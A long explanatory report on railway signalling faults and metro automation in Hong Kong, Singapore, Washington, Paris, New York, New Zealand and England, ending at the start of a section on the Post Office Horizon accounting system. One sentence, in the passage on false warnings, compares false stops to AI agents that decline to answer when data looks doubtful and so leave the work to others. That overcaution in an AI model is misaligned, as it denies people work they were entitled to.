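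At 2:41:32 a controller told the train at Central's platform 2 to depart, and C set its route across the crossover towards Admiralty station. At 2:43:53 the controller gave a normal instruction to lift a restriction on the order in which trains used Central's platforms, so that a waiting train could enter the empty platform 1. Eight seconds later C set a conflicting route for the waiting train and gave it permission to proceed.

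Both trains moved off automatically. The incoming driver saw the other train and applied the emergency brake, but his train hit it at 19 km/h. The outgoing train was travelling at 31 km/h. The impact damaged three of the outgoing train's cars and derailed part of the incoming train. One driver grazed a knee.

The panel identified three errors by the contractor. Its development documents did not record that the software would no longer copy conflict zone data, its programmers failed to make C re-create the data properly, and the software allowed C to take control without the data. If the software had checked that C's conflict zones were complete before letting it take control, the check would have caught the second error and the trains would have stayed where they were.

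EMSD's evidence for a software cause is strong. The incoming train's brakes worked normally in tests. Simulators in Hong Kong and at the contractor's development centre in Toronto reproduced the collision with the same software version, and so did a test with the computers and onboard controllers involved in the accident.

### Why earlier tests missed the fault

The contractor had already tested the shared software, so it did not repeat those tests on C. It did test specific functions of the transfer from A or B to C. But C was the only computer that had to rebuild the missing data, so it could behave differently after a switchover even though it ran the same software.

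The documents for the July 2017 change listed route requests, route authorisations and limits on train movements as data that C would not receive, but did not mention conflict zones. The contractor based its later tests and risk analysis on these documents, so nobody specifically tested whether C still protected the crossovers.

| Date | Test or approval | Why it gave little assurance about the crossover |
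|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | The contractor connected C after simulations in Toronto | The simulations did not check C's conflict zones |
| October 2018 | The contractor's safety documents allowed switchovers to C with any number of trains | The related tests showed that C could take control, but did not fully test conflicting routes |
| January 2019 | Thirty trains ran on the whole line with C on standby | C's missing data mattered only when C was in control |
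| 16 February to 17 March 2019 | MTR held eight drills | They covered events such as power failures, broken-down trains and faulty points |

The ninth drill, on 18 March, was the first that EMSD listed as simulating a failure of the zone computers. It was meant to give staff practice with a backup that the project team already considered safe. MTR had planned to use 4 trains but used 34 to imitate the morning peak. The panel concluded that the larger number made the fault more likely to appear but did not cause it, since two trains were enough for it to occur.

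EMSD thought fuller simulation might have revealed the error, and noted that the IEEE's recommended practice for testing CBTC calls for as much simulation as possible before equipment leaves the factory. Roderick Smith, a railway safety professor at Imperial College who advised EMSD, warned that tests of complex software can cover only the situations their writers imagine. That limit is real, but it is a weak excuse here, because C existed to take over when A and B failed, and keeping two trains off one crossover is among the most basic functions of signalling.

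MTR's independent safety assessor, the consultancy Arthur D. Little, had also given more general warnings. In October 2018 it reported weaknesses in the contractor's safety process. In February 2019 it said it did not believe the system fully complied with international standards. It added that the number of hidden safety defects found in the certified core software made the chance of an unsafe event unacceptably high. It repeated these concerns on 5 March, less than two weeks before the collision.

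MTR postponed the opening by six months in response, but the drills continued. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was safe for passengers, not whether it was ready for tests with moving trains. It had not identified the error in C or told MTR to stop. A separate software review, due in February, was late. EMSD thought this review might have found the error, but its consultant was doubtful. The consultant also found that poor communication had led people to misread a PowerPoint presentation as authorisation for the drill.

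MTR and EMSD agreed about the programming error but disagreed about how much responsibility MTR shared. The panel, chaired by two MTR directors, focused on the contractor. Its outside experts said MTR had good reason to rely on the contractor's safety documents. EMSD said MTR should have avoided "over-reliance on the contractor", particularly because the third computer was not part of the contractor's standard design. EMSD's criticism is persuasive because MTR had requested the third computer and had been warned repeatedly about the process that produced it.

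### Separation, simulation and a simpler backup

After the Joo Koon collision, Singapore stopped running trains between the two signalling systems. From 20 November 2017, trains on the extension ran separately from the rest of the line, and passengers took a bus between Joo Koon and the next station, Gul Circle. On some days, LTA closed parts of the line early or opened them late to give engineers more time. Full through service resumed on 27 May 2018, when the East-West Line began using CBTC on weekdays as well.

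Separation protected passengers even if other undiscovered faults remained at the boundary, because no train could carry a fault across it. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, May 2019) states that the same accident could not recur with only one system in use. That is reasonable as a claim about the boundary, but the Tsuen Wan collision shows that a single system can still lose protection when one of its computers takes over from another.

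Singapore also opened a local simulation laboratory in April 2018. LTA's *Causes for Joo Koon station Hong Kong MTR incidents different* said that railways in 40 countries had adapted Thales's system for 86 metros, but that no two CBTC systems were identical. Experience elsewhere therefore could not replace tests of Singapore's own software and track equipment. LTA's *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* (2018) stated that the collision was "not due to actions by SMRT", the operator.

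Hong Kong's remedies focused on how engineers wrote and tested the software. The contractor replaced the team responsible for the error and agreed to bring in an outside software assessor. MTR extended its own safety assessor's work to cover tests with moving trains. It also promised to improve its training simulator in Hong Kong, because engineers had needed to run simulation tests in the contractor's overseas laboratory. These measures address the missing documentation and the narrow tests, but their value depends on whether the new tests cover what the backup can do after it takes control.

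The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021) records that MTR changed the design so that the Tsuen Wan line would open with only computers A and B, and would consider adding the third computer, the backup, later. Trains might have to wait longer if both computers failed, but passengers would not depend on a backup that had already proved unsafe.

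The new signalling was originally due to open in May 2018, but by June 2020 MTR expected to finish the Tsuen Wan line around 2023. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reported a further delay, caused by software changes that were longer and more complex than MTR had expected. Night-time tests on the track ran for 18 months from mid-2024, according to The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15*. Every train covered at least 200 kilometres under the new system.

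The line switched to the new signalling on 15 March 2026, almost seven years after the collision. RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026) reported that some trains stopped slightly out of position on the first day and drivers had to move them manually. MTR deployed about 200 extra staff and temporarily kept the old signalling as a backup.

Hong Kong still had a boundary between old and new systems because the Kwun Tong, Island and Tseung Kwan O lines had not yet changed over. The Standard's *MTR tweaks late night Tsuen Wan Line trains after new signal* explains that maintenance trains working across several lines had to switch systems overnight. To make room for them, MTR adjusted the arrival times of one or two passenger trains by a few minutes between 11 p.m. and midnight.

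## How old metro lines are automated: Washington, Paris and New York

The collisions in Singapore and Hong Kong happened partway through conversions that lasted years. An old metro has to keep carrying passengers while its signalling is replaced, so engineers work in stages, and each stage gives them a different chance to find false reports. Washington has restored the semi-automatic driving it gave up in 2009 and now plans unattended trains. Paris has converted two old lines to unattended trains. New York is installing communications-based train control (CBTC) one line at a time and keeping its drivers.

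### Steps in converting a working line

Engineers start by surveying the equipment already on the line. A survey can find wiring that does not match the drawings, as at Balasore, and decayed parts that may give false readings. Surveys are slow because there is so much to check. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025) counts more than 3,500 track circuits on Washington's Metrorail, and 165 control rooms holding 28,000 relays with over 300,000 connections. At one connection a minute, checking them all against the drawings would take 5,000 hours.

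The next step is an overlay, in which crews install the new equipment while the old signalling still controls the trains. If both systems locate the same trains, any disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong, but someone has to compare them to find it. Before the Joo Koon collision, CBTC held a false record of a train for more than two hours while running in the background. Crews also need empty track to install the equipment, so they usually work for a few hours a night or during a closure. New York closed parts of its G line around the clock for 9.5 weeks, according to Mass Transit's *MTA restores G Line train service following partial 24/7 shutdowns*.

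Trials without passengers come next, on a test track or on the line at night, although a rare fault may appear only after thousands of runs. Trains with and without the new equipment then often share the line until workshops have fitted every train that needs it, which can take longer than the work on the track. Trains without the equipment cannot report their own positions, so this period also tests whether the ground equipment detects a train that sends nothing.

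Most operators then switch over in stages. WMATA plans to divide the Red Line into four segments for installation and testing, with each border at a station so that drivers can change systems while the train is standing. Working in segments should limit the area a fault affects, and engineers can apply what they learn to the next segment. Changing systems at a station does not guarantee that the new system has correct data, however, since the train at Joo Koon had also done so. WMATA expects each main line to take five to six years and the whole network about 15.

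Many railways keep a second way of detecting trains after switching to radio-based control (CBTC). Siemens is combining CBTC with axle counters on New York's Fulton and Liberty lines, according to Railway USA's *CBTC modernization for New York subway lines* (2026). Axle counters can detect trains when the radio fails, and can also reveal when a train reports the wrong position. However, the railway must install, test and maintain a second set of equipment, which reduces one of the main savings that CBTC offers.

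### Washington after the collision

WMATA suspended automatic train operation (ATO) in 2009, after the collision near Fort Totten, although the false report came from a track circuit in the automatic train protection (ATP). WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024) confirms that the same ATP protects trains in both automatic and manual operation. A driver controlling the speed by hand would have received the same false permission to proceed. Manual driving may have helped drivers react sooner to a train ahead, but it did not fix the track circuits' failure to detect trains.

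By September 2024 WMATA had addressed the cause by replacing its second-generation track circuits, the type that failed in 2009, with a newer model. It had also aligned its maintenance procedures with the manufacturers' instructions and adjusted the marker coils, trackside devices that give a train under ATO its distance from its stopping point.

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent regulator, found problems with how the remaining equipment was maintained. When it inspected the control room at Friendship Heights station in March 2022, it found dust and debris on equipment that keeps trains apart, and buckets catching some of the water that leaked in. WMSC's *Audit of Automatic Train Control (ATC) and Signals Program* (2024) describes similar conditions in other rooms. Many rooms also had tags marking "temporary" wiring changes from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s,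 and WMATA had no procedure for adding the changes to the drawings and removing the tags. Some books of drawings had torn or missing pages.

In 2022, 13 years after the Fort Totten collision, WMATA's own review found that technicians' meters could not measure the range needed for one kind of shunt test, which checks that a circuit still detects a train when its wheels make poor contact with the rails. Late that year, the units that send data from control rooms to the control centre also failed at several locations, leaving old information on the screens. WMSC warned that controllers might tell track workers that a section was empty when a train was in it.

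WMATA tried to move ahead with ATO from autumn 2022, but in summer 2023 WMSC found that WMATA was not following its own process for identifying and reducing hazards. WMATA then changed its approach and restored automatic door opening first, on the Red Line in December 2023 and on the whole network in July 2024.

The maintenance problems continued after ATO returned. In January 2026 WMSC still listed all five findings from its audit as unresolved. It expected WMATA to finish removing the old tags in 2027 and to finish one part of the work on maintenance staff's understanding of procedures in January 2028. Because these weaknesses affect ATP, they apply equally to trains driven by hand, so delaying ATO further would not have protected passengers from them.

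### The return of ATO and the station overruns

WMATA's tests covered more than 3,500 station stops and over a quarter of the fleet. Each driver spent a day in the classroom and four hours in a simulator, and had to score 100 per cent in an assessment. WMSC agreed to the use of ATO on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and passengers first travelled under it on 15 December. Some trains overshot their stopping points that day, by as little as a foot, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024).

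WMSC counts a station overrun whenever a train stops beyond the marker for an eight-car train. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) gives a figure of 133 overruns by late January, 119 of them in automatic mode. Other trains stopped short or entered stations faster than the 42 mph limit. The daily averages below follow from the published counts:

| Period | Lines | Station overruns | Average per day |
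|---|---|---|---|
| First ten days of ATO | Red | 40 | 4.0 |
| 15 December 2024 to 28 January 2025 | Red | 133 | 3.0 |
| 15 December 2024 to 8 April 2025 | Red | 217 | 1.9 |
| First ten days of ATO, from 23 May 2025 | Green and Yellow | 25 | 2.5 |
| Average reported in June 2026 | All | Not stated | 7.5 |

On 8 April 2025 WMSC refused to let WMATA extend ATO to other lines. In about 38 per cent of the 217 station overruns, the train went at least three cars too far, or 225 feet (69 metres). Paul Smith, a WMSC engineer, said the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations". WMATA replied that only three stops in 10,000 had gone wrong, and that no automatic train had passed a red signal, whereas human drivers had done so three times. Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025) reports both positions.

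Both could be right, because an overrun while ATP is working mostly causes delays and leaves doors out of line with the platform. But an overrun can be harmful when another part of the train control system uses the stopping position as an input. WMSC's audit cites a federal investigation of a fatal collision at Shady Grove in 1996, which found that a train had to stop in the right place to communicate with equipment in the station. If it overran, it might not receive the appropriate speed commands.

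The trials could not have shown how often trains would overrun. At WMATA's rate of three in 10,000, a run of 3,500 stops would produce about one overrun on average, and about 35 per cent of such runs would produce none. WMATA's pass mark for stopping performance in the trials was 98 per cent, which allows 200 failures in 10,000 stops. The system could therefore pass comfortably and still overrun several times a day in service.

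The way drivers used the controls partly caused the overruns. WMATA identified two buttons, one that stops ATO and one that cancels a station stop. From 31 December 2024 it told drivers not to press the cancel button, and to press the ATO stop button only if the train lost its programmed stop or was going faster than 20 mph at a marker 150 feet from the stopping point. Between late January and 8 April the Red Line averaged fewer than 1.5 overruns a day, less than half the earlier rate. The timing fits WMATA's explanation, although drivers were also gaining experience.

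WMSC agreed to ATO on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, six weeks after its refusal. There were 25 overruns in the first ten days, compared with the Red Line's 40. In WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow*, Smith credited the lower number partly to lessons from the Red Line about human error. The comparison suggests an improvement, but the evidence is not strong. If both launches had the same underlying rate, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in 12, and the counts are not adjusted for the number of stops. Smith also blamed the equipment for the overruns, calling it 1960s technology that WMATA had reactivated.

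ATO returned to the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 15 June 2025, completing the restoration. Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025) reports that ATO and higher speed limits had cut eight minutes from end-to-end journeys on the Red Line. A year later, WMATA (2026) reported that the cost of running a train had fallen from $13.25 to $12.38 a mile and that no train in ATO had overrun a red signal. Station overruns averaged 7.5 a day across the network, which is not evidence that stopping had improved since spring 2025, though more trains were using ATO by 2026.

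WMATA does not use ATO in severe weather, near track workers or when trains in both directions share one track. On 25 August 2025, a failed track circuit at Shaw-Howard U station forced trains onto a single track for 39 minutes. WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) confirmed from recorded data that all five trains sent through in one direction had switched to manual driving, as required. Drivers who normally supervise the system therefore have to drive manually in some of the most difficult conditions.

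### Red signals and disabled protection in 2026

A red-signal overrun, in which a train passes a stop signal without permission, is much more dangerous than a station overrun. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) counted six in the first 98 days of 2026, against 12 in all of 2025. WMSC called the increase statistically significant, but the figures alone are weak evidence that the rate rose. If overruns continued at random at the 2025 rate, six or more would happen in 98 days about one time in nine. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026) later counted 11 in 2025 rather than 12, seven of them in rail yards, and nine so far in 2026.

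WMSC did not attribute the increase to ATO. Its April inspection examined what staff did when trains stopped receiving speed commands. On the night of 18 February, four trains lost their speed commands one after another on the same track at Capitol South station. The trains stayed stopped, as they should in a fail-safe design. To get them moving, controllers let the drivers cut out ATP, so the trains would no longer brake automatically for hazards ahead.

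The rules allow this only as a last resort, on a section of track reserved for that train. Passengers must get off, and the driver must keep to 15 mph unless the controller authorises another speed. Controllers reserved the track for all four trains, but they ordered passengers off and restricted the speed only for the first. Two days later a train passed a red signal near West Falls Church. Its driver had not kept to the restricted speed with ATP cut out, which was one contributing factor.

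In this situation, safety depends on spoken instructions. Yet WMSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that Metrorail lacked a reliable radio system and enough controllers. WMSC also found that the rules conflicted on how much track to reserve. The danger came from the procedure for moving trains again after a right-side failure had stopped them safely.

### Washington's plan for unattended trains

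When WMATA restored ATO, it reused a system from the 1970s. It now wants to replace that system with CBTC on the Red Line, install platform doors and modify the trains to run unattended. The Red Line is WMATA's oldest line and shares the least track with others. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* (2026) estimates the cost at $1.6 billion, of which the six-year budget adopted in April 2026 provides $913 million. WMATA hopes that federal grants will cover up to 60 per cent of the total. It describes the project as the first conversion of an existing US line to full automation.

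In spring 2026, specialists from London, Copenhagen, Madrid and Honolulu reviewed the plans. They supported hiring an independent safety assessor and using a separate test track at Greenbelt before any testing on the Red Line. They also recommended reserving enough time on the test track and checking whether older systems, such as the trains, were reliable enough for unattended running. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) schedules the assessor's contract for summer 2027, which is early enough to influence the design.

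Trains could run without staff in the cab as early as 2033, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026). WMSC would first have to see the new system complete WMATA's safety certification process, according to *WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation* (FOX 5 DC, 2026).

### Paris and the move to unattended trains

Paris began with a new line, Line 14, which opened in 1998 as the world's first high-capacity automated metro line. In 2004 officials decided to convert Line 1, the busiest on the network and more than a century old, and they finished in 2012. Line 4 became automated in 2022, and Line 13 should follow by 2035. These dates come from a case study in WMATA's 2025 plan, which also reports that punctuality rose from 79 to 98 per cent. WMATA was arguing for its own project, and the case study does not separate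 the effect of removing drivers from that of new signalling.

A line converted to unattended trains has no driver watching the track, so it also needs another way to keep trains from hitting people and objects. Operators often prefer platform doors to sensors for this, and Copenhagen's experience shows why. Its metro opened in 2002 with doors at underground stations and obstacle sensors at those above ground. The sensors reported too many obstacles that were not there, and each false alarm could stop a train. In 2014 and 2015 the operator fitted doors at the remaining stations. With doors, fewer people and objects reach the track, so there are fewer hazards to detect.

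Madrid is trying to convert faster. Work on Line 6, its busiest, began in March 2025, and the operator plans to run the line unattended by July 2027. It is closing sections of the line as well as working at night, and has timed the project to coincide with the introduction of new trains and planned renewal of the track and power supply. This approach means some loss of service during the work, but it shortens the time that old and new equipment must operate together.

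### New York's line-by-line programme

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) is replacing signals without removing drivers. It has installed communications-based train control (CBTC) on the 7, L and Queens Boulevard lines, where trains now run up to 10 per cent faster, according to the MTA's *Governor Hochul Announces Major Congestion Pricing Funded Subway Improvement*. The MTA says its newer projects cost over 33 per cent less per mile than earlier ones. Its plan for 2025 to 2029 includes eight more lines and over 75 miles of track.

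On the G line, one late component is delaying the whole system. At the time of the closures, the project to replace the line's 1930s signals was expected to cost $368 million. 6sqft's *G train signal upgrades delayed until 2029* (2025) puts the cost at $624 million. Crews should finish the northern part by the end of 2027 and the rest in 2028, but the new system will not start until 2029 because the trains' 5G radios are late. In March 2026, the MTA sought approval for a $121 million contract with Siemens, without competitive bidding, that included this equipment for 420 trains on three lines (MTA, 2026).

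Other projects have had similar trouble. Time Out's *Every single NYC subway signal upgrade is behind schedule* (2025) reports that officials blamed the delays on obsolete radio equipment, contractors' mistakes and a shortage of engineers who understood either the old signals or the new ones. One project in Queens finished four years late. The shortage of engineers could also affect safety, because finding a false report at the boundary between two systems requires people who understand both.

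The latest project covers the A and C lines in Brooklyn and Queens, where some signals are nearly a century old. In December 2025, the MTA selected a $1.39 billion contract for design and construction, with a separate $235 million contract for 25 years of maintenance. Railpace's *New York Governor Hochul Announces Major Congestion Pricing-Funded Subway Improvement Projects* presents the competition between three bidders as a success in a highly specialised market. Work began in October 2026, when Metro Magazine's *New York MTA Launches Historic $1.9B Signal, Track Modernization Project* (2026) put the total at $1.9 billion.

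### Whether the slowness makes trains safer

Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that supports transit automation, told McMurray that "the transit world is where innovation goes to die". He argues that trains on fixed tracks should be much easier to automate than cars on open roads. Steering and avoiding other traffic are easier to automate on a train. But a train often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see, so it depends more on reports about the track beyond view, which come from the old signalling.

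Washington's record supports some of the caution. WMSC found gaps in the hazard process in 2023, and launching the lines separately let WMATA apply lessons from the Red Line to the next two. David King, who studies urban planning at Arizona State University, says the public tolerates far less failure from government services than from private companies. Clarke, WMATA's chief executive, acknowledged that the 2009 crash "paralyzed" the agency's plans for further automation for years.

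However, a long delay makes a system safer only if people use the time to test and repair it, and most of the 15 years without ATO were not spent on verification. The certification that led to its return took about two years, and the dispute over station overruns added six weeks. After 13 years, some WMATA technicians still lacked suitable meters, and the agency could not show that it had made dozens of the safety improvements it had identified since 2009.

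John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, says that passengers on an unattended train might have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. Better signalling does not remove this hazard. Clarke says WMATA will still need staff to respond to emergencies, but the number of staff matters less than how quickly they could reach a train in a tunnel. Samuelsen's objection applies to removing staff from trains and is not a reason to delay CBTC with drivers on board.

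Funding and procurement cause delays with less safety benefit. WMATA expects few regulatory problems with CBTC itself, but it expects platform doors to set the pace of federal review because they alter historic stations. These reviews will examine the doors' appearance and the effects of construction, not whether the signalling reports trains correctly. In New York, crews will finish installing the G line's new trackside equipment before the line's regular trains have the radios they need. Engineers cannot use that delay to check position reports from those trains, because trains without the radios cannot send any.

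## Khandallah and Elstow, 2026: when a fault tells a train to stop

Two accidents in June 2026 began, like the incident at Capitol South in Washington, with right-side failures. At Khandallah, a suburb of Wellington in New Zealand, a signal stayed at red because the track beyond it falsely showed as occupied. A passenger train passed the signal and hit a concrete block. At Elstow, near Bedford in England, a fault in a train's warning equipment stopped the train on the main line, and another train ran into the back of it. In both cases the signal was correctly at red, given the track state reported to the interlocking. Investigators have established most of the sequence of events, but have not yet explained why either train passed the red signal.

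### Khandallah: a red signal and a diverted train

The Johnsonville Line runs between Wellington and a suburb about 10 kilometres to the north. It has a single track between stations and two tracks at Khandallah. On the evening of 6 June the control system was in automatic mode, which means that it changed signals and points to suit the timetable without a controller's help. TAIC, New Zealand's transport accident investigator, reconstructed the events from signal logs and the train's data recorder in its interim report on inquiry RO-2026-105:

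| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:50:31 p.m. | As a northbound train approached Khandallah, the track south of the station began to register as occupied by another train. An error message appeared on the controller's screen |
| 6:50:56 | The train entered the station and the message disappeared, but the track behind it still showed as occupied |
| About 6:58 | The same train left Johnsonville to return south |
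| About 7:05 | It passed a signal warning that the next one might be at stop, and drew up at Khandallah's platform |
| 7:05:49 | The train manager closed the doors and gave the driver permission to leave the platform |
| 7:06:12 | The train passed the red signal at the south end of the station, and its emergency brake came on |
| 7:06:14 | It passed a trackside device meant to trip its brakes, but the trip lever on the train did not activate |
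| 7:06:16 | It lost power and then hit the block at 33 km/h |

The driver and the train manager needed hospital treatment, and four of the eight passengers had minor injuries. The crew were too badly hurt to act, and the control centre received no emergency alert from the train. The centre learned of the accident from the emergency services, after passengers and people in nearby homes called them.

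An interlocking cannot distinguish a false "occupied" reading from a real train. At Khandallah it held the signal at red, which automatically set the points for a runaway line, a dead-end track that keeps a train off the single line when another may be coming the other way. This would have been the right response to a real train, but TAIC's account mentions no other train on the single line that evening, so the points apparently diverted the train from an empty track towards a concrete block.

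The brake trip is the only protective equipment that TAIC reports as having failed. When a signal is at stop, a fixed arm beside the track should catch a lever on the train and apply the brakes. The failure probably made little difference here, because the emergency brake had come on two seconds earlier. It would matter more if a driver passed the signal without braking. Even then, a working trip would have acted only about two seconds before the train reached the block, because it was on the runaway line itself.

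TAIC has not yet explained why the lever failed, who or what applied the emergency brake, or why the track registered as occupied. It lists a broken rail, a faulty electrical connection and excessive moisture among the possible causes of such readings.

The signal before the station warned the driver of a possible red ahead. After the stop, a green light and a sound in the cab confirmed that the doors were closed and that the train manager had given permission to leave. The red signal still applied, but the most recent indication in the cab was to go. TAIC has not said whether this affected the driver.

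### A warning that lasted 25 seconds

The error message on the controller's screen made no sound and disappeared after 25 seconds, although the fault remained. It appeared because the system had detected more than one train in a single section, which should not happen. This check was useful as an invariant, but once the real train had left the section, only the false reading remained, and the message cleared because one train in a section is normal.

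The train passed the red signal about 15 minutes later. During that time, a controller who knew of the fault could have warned the driver or asked technicians to examine the track. TAIC has not said whether the controller saw the message. The line was running in automatic mode, so the controller had little reason to watch this section closely. The screen also showed red signals as grey to reduce clutter, so a signal held at red by a fault would have looked like any other red signal.

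A message that stayed on the screen until someone acknowledged it would have been easier to notice. A sound would have helped too, but only if such alarms were rare, since Metrorail's staff had learned to ignore thousands of them a week.

### How the Automatic Warning System works

Most British drivers rely on signals beside the track, and the Automatic Warning System (AWS) draws their attention to each one. The Nightly's *Bedford train crash* (2026) explains how it works:

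1. As a train approaches a signal, magnets on the track trigger equipment on the train.
2. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab.
3. If the signal shows anything else, a horn sounds and the driver must press a button to acknowledge it.
4. A visual indicator then stays on in the cab as a reminder.
5. If the driver does not press the button quickly enough, the emergency brake comes on.

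The last step is fail-safe, because a driver who has fallen ill or is not paying attention will probably not press the button. However, the same horn sounds for a yellow signal, which tells the driver to prepare to stop, and for a red one. Pressing the button also prevents the automatic braking. The driver then has to slow the train, and AWS does not check whether they do. AWS therefore gives much less protection than the automatic train protection (ATP) on Metrorail, which enforces the speed limit whether or not the driver responds.

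### Elstow: a stopped train and a red signal

On 19 June 2026 the 3:50 p.m. train from Nottingham to London stopped unexpectedly about 4 kilometres south of Bedford. In its first statement, on 24 June, RAIB attributed the stop to a fault in the train's AWS equipment that applied its brakes, according to The Nightly. The train's presence turned the signal behind it, WH154, red.

The 4:40 p.m. from Corby to London was following on the same line. It passed two yellow signals before reaching the red one, according to Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026), a law firm's summary of the June statement. The rest of the sequence comes from RAIB's interim report of 1 October, as covered in Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*. The Corby train was travelling at about 58 mph (93 km/h) and accelerating when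 it passed WH154. Its front camera video confirms that the signal was red. The train reached about 76 mph on a right-hand curve before the driver first braked, around 10 seconds before the collision. It hit the stationary train at about 50 mph.

The driver of the Corby train, Shaun Burton, died. More than 160 of the estimated 257 people on the two trains were injured, and both trains derailed.

Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train* reported in June that the train passed the signal at 76 mph. The October figures corrected this, showing that the train gained about 18 mph after passing the signal. The investigators therefore have to explain why it accelerated towards an occupied section as well as why it did not stop at the red signal.

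The driver may have misread the signal or expected it to clear, but drivers can also fail to respond to a warning for reasons unrelated to the signalling. RAIB (2019) investigated an incident at Sandy, north of London, in which a driver felt unwell and was reaching for medication as the train approached an emergency speed restriction. The driver received audible and visual warnings but did not slow down. The incident shows why investigators cannot infer a driver's reasoning from the train's speed alone, though it is not evidence about Elstow.

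### The warnings at Elstow

According to *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (Turner, 2026), the interim report found that the Corby train's driver acknowledged an AWS warning and that the train kept accelerating. If so, AWS worked as designed, and the driver's acknowledgement prevented it from applying the brakes.

Turner also reports that the first train's AWS sounded a warning after the train passed a green signal, and that the train then braked to a stop. In the weeks after the accident, another train of the same new type, Hitachi's class 810, received a false warning at the same signal, which was again green. Turner's article confuses the two trains in places, so these details need confirmation. If they are right, a problem with the equipment at that signal, or with how the new trains respond to it, is a more likely explanation than a random fault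 in one train.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, says the interim report revealed missed warnings and "unrecognised alarms". This description does not identify the alarms or who failed to recognise them, so it does not establish whether the first train stopped because its driver did not acknowledge a false warning in time, or because the faulty equipment would have applied the brakes anyway. Better training or a clearer alarm might help prevent the first kind of stop, but only repairing the equipment would help prevent the second.

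RAIB is still investigating why the train passed WH154 at red. The rail regulator, ORR, is investigating separately under health and safety law (ORR, 2026).

### Protecting a train that has stopped

Stopping protects a train from whatever may be ahead of it, but leaves it exposed to trains coming from behind. The signalling must detect the stationary train and turn the signal behind it to red, as it did at Elstow. This protection can fail. RAIB's *Report 11/2023* (2023) describes an incident at South Wingfield, Derbyshire, in October 2022, when a train unexpectedly met a red signal and the next train then entered the same signal section.

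The following train must also obey the red signal. In Britain, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal fitted with the system. The speeds in RAIB's interim report suggest that automatic braking at WH154 would have prevented the Elstow collision.

The Corby train slowed from 76 to 50 mph in about 10 seconds, a deceleration of about 1.16 metres per second squared, and covered about 280 metres. Before that, it had accelerated from 58 to 76 mph, which would take about 240 metres even at 1 metre per second squared, a fast rate for a train already at that speed. The signal was therefore probably at least 520 metres from the stationary train. Braking at 1.16 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 58 mph would stop in about 290 metres. If the brakes had come on at the signal, the Corby train would have had at least 230 metres to spare,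 enough to allow for several seconds' delay before they took full effect.

At Khandallah, the emergency brake came on at the signal, but the train still hit the block about four seconds later. Preventing that collision would have required stopping the train before the signal or keeping it from leaving the platform. The position of an automatic brake therefore matters as much as whether the railway has one.

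TAIC had already called for stronger engineering controls in New Zealand. 1News' *Freight train blew past stop signals towards rail truck on tracks* (2026) reports TAIC's findings on an earlier incident, in which a freight train passed stop signals and entered a section occupied by a maintenance vehicle. TAIC considered it virtually certain that the European Train Control System, which supervises a train's speed and applies its brakes, would have stopped the train before it reached that section. It also found that trains passed stop signals 3.2 times per million kilometres in 2025, up from 1.2 in 2020 and above the benchmark of one set by KiwiRail, which runs the network.

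This rate is per kilometre travelled, not per red signal met, so it could rise because drivers respond less reliably to red signals or because trains meet more of them, for instance when track circuits are faulty. The distinction matters for estimating the harm from right-side failures, since each false "occupied" reading can create a red signal that a driver must notice and obey.

An illustrative calculation shows how this risk depends on the protection. Suppose that faults cause 500 unnecessary red signals a year on a network, and that drivers pass one in 10,000 of them. A train would then pass such a signal about once every 20 years. If automatic braking failed to stop one in 100 of those trains, a train would get past both safeguards about once every 2,000 years. This assumes that the driver and the braking equipment fail independently, unlike the two safeguards on the Cambrian lines.

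Reducing the number of false stops also helps, and the benefit may be larger than calculated. If AWS often sounds its horn at green signals, drivers have reason to suspect a fault when they hear it, and some may respond more slowly when the signal is yellow or red. There is no evidence that this happened at Elstow, where the false warning was on the first train and a different driver passed the red signal. But this possibility is a reason to treat repeated false warnings as a safety problem, even when each one only delays a train. AI agents that decline to answer when data looks doubtful have a similar drawback, because someone else must then do the work. A railway cannot avoid false stops by ignoring doubtful readings, since the next "occupied" reading may come from a real train.

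## Old business software as a source of false readings

The right-side failures at Khandallah and Elstow produced a red signal and a stopped train, but a fault in business software may produce only a wrong number, such as a false account balance or stock count. The best-documented example predates AI agents. For more than a decade, managers and courts in Britain relied on false figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. In a much smaller incident in July 2025, an AI coding agent reportedly tried to move a user's files into a folder it had failed to create.

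### Horizon and double-entry bookkeeping

Horizon recorded sales, cash and stock at branches run by sub-postmasters, who worked for the Post Office under contract. If a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

*Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) traces the Horizon system to a 1996 project to pay welfare benefits by card. When that project collapsed in 1999, the Post Office and its supplier, later part of Fujitsu, adapted the system to replace the branches' paper accounts. Over the next decade they added banking, debit cards and other services. In 2010 a new version, Horizon Online, moved transaction records from the branches to a central database, but many of the older central programs stayed in use. Fraser, the High Court judge who heard a claim by 555 sub-postmasters, warned that this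 history does not in itself show how well the system performed.

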